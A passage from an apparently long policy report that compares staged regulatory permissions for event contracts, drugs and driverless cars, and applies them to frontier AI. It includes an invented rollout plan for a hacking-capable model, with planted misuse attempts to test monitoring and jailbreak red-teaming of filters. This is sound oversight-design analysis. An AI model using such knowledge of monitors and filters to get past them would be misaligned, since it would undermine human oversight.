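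The amounts at stake can still be large. Sports contracts drew about $6 billion in trading in December 2025, according to CFTC figures that Gayed quotes. If a three-month review had begun at the end of the month and sports volume had grown at the overall rate Macquarie gives, traders would have exchanged another $24 billion before the agency decided. Monthly volume would by then have reached about $9 billion.

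Refusing a contract after trading has begun harms more parties. Some losses occur only once, such as those from closing customers' positions and writing off what brokers spent on connecting to the market. Others continue, including exchanges' lost fees and customers' lost enjoyment or hedging. The CFTC acknowledged in its June proposal that it might refuse contracts after trading had begun, which would cause traders to lose their positions. It called trading during a review the "inevitable result of the statutory structure".

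However, the harm that a refusal prevents also grows with the market. If a contract does damage, stopping it once it is twice as large prevents about twice as much future damage. So, apart from the one-off costs, growth doesn't make refusal a worse decision on the merits. It does make refusal harder politically, because the people who lose from it know who they are and can organize, while those it protects often don't know that they would have been harmed. Kalshi's phone app had more daily users than either DraftKings or FanDuel by the World Cup, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also cites an estimate that prediction markets' activity had risen from 9 percent of legal American sports-betting volume at the start of the year to about 27 percent, though the two industries count volume differently.

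Court cases last far longer than reviews and do not necessarily slow a market down. Kalshi lost several rulings in late 2025, yet its volume reached $2.3 billion in the week ending December 21, according to The National Law Review. A market growing 475 percent a year would be 33 times as large after two years. No market could keep that up for long, but even at a much lower rate, the market a court ruled on would be very different from the one the lawsuit was originally about.

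The election refusals of 2012 and 2023 caused so little disruption for the same reason. Nadex and Kalshi held off trading during the reviews, so volume stayed at zero and the CFTC had no positions to close. The sandbox's volume limits have a similar effect.

### Reliance, incumbents, precedent and rivals

Of the five mechanisms in the opening section, reliance has the strongest support. Congress ended the box-office contracts before anyone had traded them, and the government stopped Fable 5 three days after its launch. Makena had been on sale for more than eight years when advisers recommended withdrawal, and ending it took another 41 months. Staff tried to close PredictIt when it was almost eight years old, but they failed. The cases also differ in other ways, including the law and the seriousness of the harm, so reliance is probably only part of the reason the older permissions were harder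 to end.

Regulators seem to find it easier to remove part of a permission than all of it. Nearly two years after sports contracts appeared, the December rule on event contracts barred those on injuries and on single actions by players. This shows that regulators can sometimes narrow a permission even after its use has grown. But the rule still allowed contracts on who wins, so exchanges kept their main product and had less reason to fight. The FDA similarly narrowed its permission for Elevidys, which remains on sale for patients who can walk.

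Incumbents have been less predictable. The film studios got the ban they wanted, while DraftKings started its own prediction market. Gayed reported that DraftKings' shares rose about 1 percent on the morning the CFTC approved the December rule, while the wider market fell by about the same amount. Shares of Robinhood, which sells event contracts as a broker, fell 4 percent. These prices don't suggest that investors saw the rule as a disaster for established bookmakers, but one morning's prices are weak evidence, and the agency had proposed limits on advertising the day before.

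Precedent has both supported and discouraged refusals. The 2012 refusal of Nadex's contracts supported the 2023 refusal of Kalshi's, and Kalshi's court victory then made any further refusal riskier. The existence of a market can also change opinions without any formal precedent. In 2010, Senator Blanche Lincoln argued that contracts on events like the Super Bowl would serve no real commercial purpose. In an April 2026 letter quoted by the CFTC, she wrote that the Super Bowl had "strong commercial value" because of its effects on advertising, clothing sales and hospitality. She was no longer a senator and was writing from the Lincoln Policy Group, so her interests may have changed along with her views.

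Polymarket and DraftKings widened the pathway for sports contracts by following Kalshi. The effect of competition is less clear among AI developers. OpenAI restricted its cyber model after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so competitors may copy limits as well as permissions.

### Few cases, missing failures and a change of government

Twelve cases are too few to separate all these influences. They are also not a random sample, since they are in the table partly because something notable happened to them. A limited permission that lapsed unused and without complaint would be much less likely to attract lawyers or journalists.

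Early failures are especially hard to find. The draft order against ErisX is known only because a commissioner mentioned it. The CFTC received many requests for guidance on event contracts from 2005, but most led to no published decision. In the year before the June 2026 proposal, the agency reviewed 28 applications for two kinds of exchange license. It had approved seven and was still considering the other 21. Applicants can fail without a formal refusal, since a discouraged firm can withdraw, and other firms may never apply.

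Accelerated approval is least affected by this problem because researchers can trace every approval since 1992. The shares of approvals that converted or ended are therefore reliable, unlike any figure for the other fields. However, the count starts only after approval, so it leaves out drugs that the FDA turned down.

The change of government in 2025 is the most serious rival explanation for the event-contract cases. The CFTC dropped its appeal against Kalshi after the new administration took office (Mayer Brown, 2026), and staff raised PredictIt's limits two months later. When Michael Selig withdrew the 2024 proposal, he blamed it on the "prior administration," according to Markets Media's *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal* (2026). A sympathetic commission could explain much of this without any theory about filings, reliance or growth.

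Comparisons within cases answer part of the objection. Kalshi's election contracts went on sale in October 2024, under the same commission that had refused them. Iowa's limits stayed the same under five presidents from both parties, including Donald Trump, so friendly leadership does not widen a permission if nobody asks. The current administration has supported sports contracts but also briefly imposed strict limits on Anthropic's models. Politics clearly matters, but a general preference for deregulation cannot explain both actions.

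Politics and procedure probably both mattered for sports contracts. Nobody objected in 2025 because the leadership had changed, and the right to self-certify meant the contracts could go ahead as long as nobody objected. Nadex's return with election contracts in November 2025 doesn't help separate the two influences, because it followed both a court ruling and a change of leadership.

The CFTC is now trying to make a later reversal harder. Its October 2026 proposal aimed to confirm its authority over sports, politics and culture contracts and put them "beyond the reach of states", in the words of Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. If the courts accept that authority, fewer people will be able to narrow the permission, and a future test of the political explanation will depend largely on who runs the agency.

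The AI cases are also much newer than the others. PredictIt's stake limit looked permanent for more than ten years before staff raised it, and some accelerated approvals took almost seven years to convert. Anthropic first restricted its models' hacking abilities in April 2026, and eight months is too short to conclude that the restriction is permanent.

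## What this implies for phased permissions for frontier AI

The earlier cases can guide regulators of frontier AI only where the models resemble drugs, contracts or start-ups in the ways that affected whether permissions stayed narrow or widened, and in some of those ways the models are very different.

### How frontier models differ from drugs and contracts

The FDA permits one use of one drug, and the molecule stays the same while the drug is on sale. The developer of a frontier model can retrain it, loosen its filters or connect it to new tools. A permission could apply to one version of the model, but then every update would need a new one. It could apply to the developer, as the CFTC's license applies to an exchange, but then it would cover models that nobody has tested. Or it could apply to a class of capability, such as hacking, which someone would have to define and measure. Anthropic's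 own limits apply to classes of capability, and they have carried over from one Mythos-class model to the next.

New models also arrive much faster than new drugs. In 2026 Anthropic released a new version of Fable about every 12 weeks. Cancer drugs that convert to regular approval take a median of 3.1 years, enough time for about 13 versions of Fable at that pace. A long study of one model's effects would therefore describe a product people no longer use. Evidence about filters and monitoring can carry over to new models, since developers reuse them, but evidence about a model's abilities goes out of date with the next large improvement.

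Developers can cut off access to a model that runs on their own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in one evening, but they can't recall a model once they have published its files. Any limited stage therefore has to come before publication. Even when developers cut off a hosted model, users keep what they learned from it, including any software flaws it found.

Harm is also harder to measure during the limited stage. Researchers can count deaths in a drug trial, but people who misuse an AI model try to hide it, and a developer picks its first users because they seem unlikely to misuse it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists uncertainty about later effects among the particular difficulties of deciding whether to release a model. A trial with 50 trusted organizations can show whether the model is useful and whether the monitoring works, but not how the public will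 behave, however long the trial lasts.

Finally, the FDA's limits apply to every company that sells drugs in the United States, but a foreign developer can publish a model for anyone to download. Anthropic expected many rivals to match its Mythos-class models within a year. Once such models are freely available, restricting an American one mostly inconveniences defenders. This is a good reason to keep limited stages short, though a weaker one for abilities that only one or two developers have.

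### California's driverless-car permits

Driverless cars have more in common with hosted AI models than drugs do, because AI software drives them and the company can restrict a whole fleet remotely. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether such cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers for driverless rides. The DMV limits each permit to an "operational design domain", the conditions the company has designed its cars to drive in, such as areas, types of road and weather. A company needs the DMV's approval before expanding that domain.

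The first commercial permits for Cruise and Waymo were narrow. The California DMV (2021) let Cruise operate on surface streets in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could use roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the dates when Waymo's permission to carry paying passengers without a driver widened.

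| Area | Waymo applied | CPUC approved | Time | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 8 months | The Commission |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 6 weeks | Staff, later upheld by the Commission |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 8 weeks | Staff |
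| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 6.5 months | Staff |

The Commission had already set the criteria, so staff only had to check that Waymo's passenger safety plan met them to decide the later requests. This made two of the three expansions quick, but it also limited objections. In 2026 San Diego's transit agency complained that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolleys and that cities should have a say. Staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking.

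Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had much cruder tools for narrowing a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and that it had taken action against only two companies. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had obstructed emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck, the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On October 2, the driver of another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV ended Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver after claims that the company had concealed the dragging. Cruise never regained that permission, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi business.

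Rules adopted on April 28, 2026 now let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or weather conditions without ending its permit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem.

The DMV used these powers on Waymo within seven months. On May 18 some Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company paused freeway rides nationwide and resumed them in late July after updating its software. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that in November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101, and another appeared to try to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. From November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway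 in the state. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that it will keep testing with trained specialists.

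The DMV acted within days of the November incidents, and its ban stopped the dangerous use while leaving the rest of the business alone. Passengers lost some time on longer trips. Waymo didn't fight the order and suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. But the company had already tried to fix the same problem once, and the fix had failed. The published conditions describe what Waymo must demonstrate without setting a number of miles or tests, so the DMV could again accept a fix that doesn't work.

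A limit on an AI model would also be harder to define. A freeway is easy to tell from a city street, but a request to find a bug in the user's own program looks much like a request to find a bug in someone else's.

### Choices in designing a staged permission

A limited stage that expires unless renewed gives the holder a reason to produce evidence, as in the British sandbox. But users could lose a tool they rely on because an official missed a deadline, so the permission should continue if the regulator is late, as in the British plan for provisional financial licenses. Expiry makes more sense for the limited stage than for general access, when millions of people may depend on the model.

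Criteria written in advance can speed up widening, as they did for Waymo, and they make it harder for officials to favor one company. They also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of early regulations that decided which models to cover by the computing power used in pretraining, a measure that has since become a poor guide. Criteria also mean little if the developer alone decides whether it has met them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's rules under which the chief executive and another company officer made that decision and then informed the board.

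The evidence for starting studies before release comes mainly from cancer drugs, whose early approvals converted to full approval about two years sooner when the confirmatory trial had already begun. California now requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary self-driving cars at each stage before commercial service, which is very little for a large company. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, or about 61,000 a day, so it could meet the requirement for a stage in less than a day. A minimum like this can screen out unprepared firms, but it won't reveal rare failures. The opposite risk is requiring evidence that small developers can't afford.

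The experience with sports contracts counts against letting developers self-certify new uses of their AI models. But requiring prior approval for every use also looks impractical, given how many event contracts there are and that AI models probably have far more uses. The best compromise is probably to let developers add ordinary uses freely but require approval for a short list of dangerous capabilities. The list would need clear definitions, since the CFTC lost in court partly because nobody had defined "gaming". It would also have to cover who may obtain each capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing capability thresholds cover what developers should do as their models improve but include little on who may obtain the capability.

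Suspending a new product during a review keeps the market from growing before the regulator decides, as with the election contracts that the CFTC refused. Suspending a model that people already use is much more disruptive, as Fable 5's 19 days off the market showed. A better rule would let existing users stay but admit no new ones until the review ends. The regulator would need a deadline, because otherwise it could keep a developer waiting indefinitely.

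If officials publish a route out of the limited stage, developers and excluded users know what would change the decision. Iowa's market stayed small partly because it had no published route. Officials could publish the procedure, deadlines and pass marks while keeping the test questions secret.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron that runs only on the company's servers and is better at hacking than any model the public can use. A regulator has the legal power to limit access to that ability. The dates and numbers below are illustrative.

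| Date in 2027 | Who may use Heron | What the developer must show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | 50 vetted organizations, for six weeks | It catches at least 95 of 100 planted attempts at misuse within 24 hours |
| March 15 | 1,000 vetted organizations, for four weeks | Outside testers spend 3,000 hours on the public filters without finding a universal jailbreak |
| April 12 | The public, with filters on hacking; vetted users keep fuller access | It reports serious incidents within 72 hours, and passes both tests again after each major change |

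An outside examiner makes the planted attempts by secretly using some of the vetted accounts to behave like an attacker. This tests the monitoring without waiting for a real crime. If the developer catches 95 of 100 attempts, its true detection rate for attempts of that kind is probably between 89 and 98 percent. Real attackers may try things that the examiner didn't think of.

The jailbreak test begins on February 1, so that its results are ready by April. Twenty-five people working full time could complete its 3,000 hours in three weeks. If testers need *H* hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*H*). If the average is 1,000 hours, the chance that they find none in 3,000 is about 5 percent. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the average is more than 1,000 hours.

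Some attackers may still get through after the developer passes the test. If they are as skilled as the testers and spend 100,000 hours on Heron in its first month, they could find up to about 100 jailbreaks. The regulator therefore steps in only if someone uses a jailbreak in a serious attack or the developer can't block a known one within 72 hours, because a stop condition triggered by any jailbreak would shut the model down almost at once. When the regulator steps in, a weaker model answers all public requests related to hacking, while Heron answers everything else. The filters go back to their earlier setting only after the developer passes the 3,000-hour test again, a stricter condition than the one Waymo met in July. The regulator would order a full shutdown only if the filters could no longer contain the danger, for example if Heron itself were attacking other computers.

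If the developer files no results by March 15, the first stage ends and the 50 organizations lose access. If it files on time but the regulator is late in deciding, the organizations keep access but no new ones can join. After two weeks of delay, the regulator must publish its reasons, and the developer can ask a court to order a decision.

The permission is based on Heron's hacking ability, so a successor that scores no higher on the hacking tests can go straight to the public with the same filters. A successor that is much better at hacking starts again with 50 organizations. Heron's developer would probably have a successor ready by late spring, so if the limited stage lasted much longer than these ten weeks, Heron would be out of date by the time the public got it.

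The regulator should publish the share of flaws found by defenders that have been fixed, but should not make it a condition of general release. The figure matters because a head start for defenders is useful only if the flaws they find are fixed. But software companies do the fixing, so if release required, say, half of the flaws to be fixed, a slow company could hold up Heron indefinitely.

### Proposals for licensing frontier AI

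No US regulator has clear legal power to run a scheme like this. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would introduce licensed private auditors called independent verification organizations.

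Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, goes further. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes several tiers of developers, with each tier also subject to the duties of those below it. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft, and that three of the four triggers for a report require no actual harm. Another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the bill for using only one line in the definitions section to set up the office that would license the auditors and decide when a changed model counts as substantially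 modified. That second decision matters because it would determine which updates need a new assessment.

Other proposals focus on stopping dangerous models. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a still unpublished bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that such powers are of little use until someone defines the evidence that would trigger them. The Commerce Department's action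 against Fable 5, which followed no published standard, supports this objection.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level, and place independent examiners inside the companies. The framework is modelled on rules for nuclear materials and dangerous germs. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would license each deployment instead of each model, using a score for risk, alignment, effects on others, control and ease of auditing. This is closest to California's permits, which cover particular driving conditions. But a general-purpose model has so many deployments that officials would have to group them, and how they did so would decide most cases.

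These bills and frameworks mostly cover minimum standards and emergency stops. A regulator could adopt nearly all of them and still have no set procedure for expanding access to a model from 50 users to 1,000.

### Planned adaptation

Scholars of regulation use the term "planned adaptation" for rules that set out in advance what evidence officials will collect and when they will revise the rules based on it. The sunset laws discussed earlier set a date but required little evidence to be collected. California's new driverless-car rules require more. Companies must now report when their cars get stuck in traffic lanes, which the DMV had previously learned from social media and news reports.

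The DMV took 20 months to go from a first draft of those rules to the final version. Anthropic would release about seven versions of a model in that time. AI rules therefore need to separate the parts that change quickly from those that don't. Congress or an agency could set the procedure, deadlines and rights of appeal, and let technical staff update the tests every few months. Relative definitions also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so the threshold moves as the technology improves.

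An expiry date on rules is riskier than one on a permission. DLA Piper notes that two sections of the Great American AI Act draft would lapse after three years. That would push Congress to review them, but if it did nothing, the duties would disappear. If a limited permission expires and no one acts, the stricter rules still apply.

### Capture, delay and limits that never lift

Critics of licensing fear that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, and these companies have already been involved in the drafting. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a blueprint for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Large developers can also afford tests that would ruin a small one. To address these problems, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes lighter duties for smaller developers,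 a waiting period before officials can move into industry, and panels that include outsiders. The FRONTIER Act would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent. These measures would help, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so auditors will depend on very few clients. Published criteria are probably a better protection, because outsiders can then see when a favored company is approved without meeting them.

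Delay is a stronger objection for AI than for drugs, because a 90-day review like the CFTC's would last longer than the interval between some models. Delay also hurts defenders, who need the best tools before attackers get something similar. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says private auditors can move faster than a federal regulator. They may well do so, but the developers who hire them also want speed, so an auditor could win business by being lenient. Narrowing the review to a few dangerous capabilities would save time without that conflict of interest, and GPT-5.6's 13-day preview shows that officials can move quickly when they want to.

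Limits can also stay too narrow for too long. A university biologist blocked by a filter has little influence over a developer, and officials don't get blamed for discoveries that limits prevented. Expiry dates and deadlines would force someone to review the limits, but they can't make a cautious official loosen them. Competition may do more, because a developer that keeps a tight limit after its rivals have dropped theirs will lose customers. But competition pushes just as strongly against limits that ought to stay, so it can't replace a decision based on evidence.
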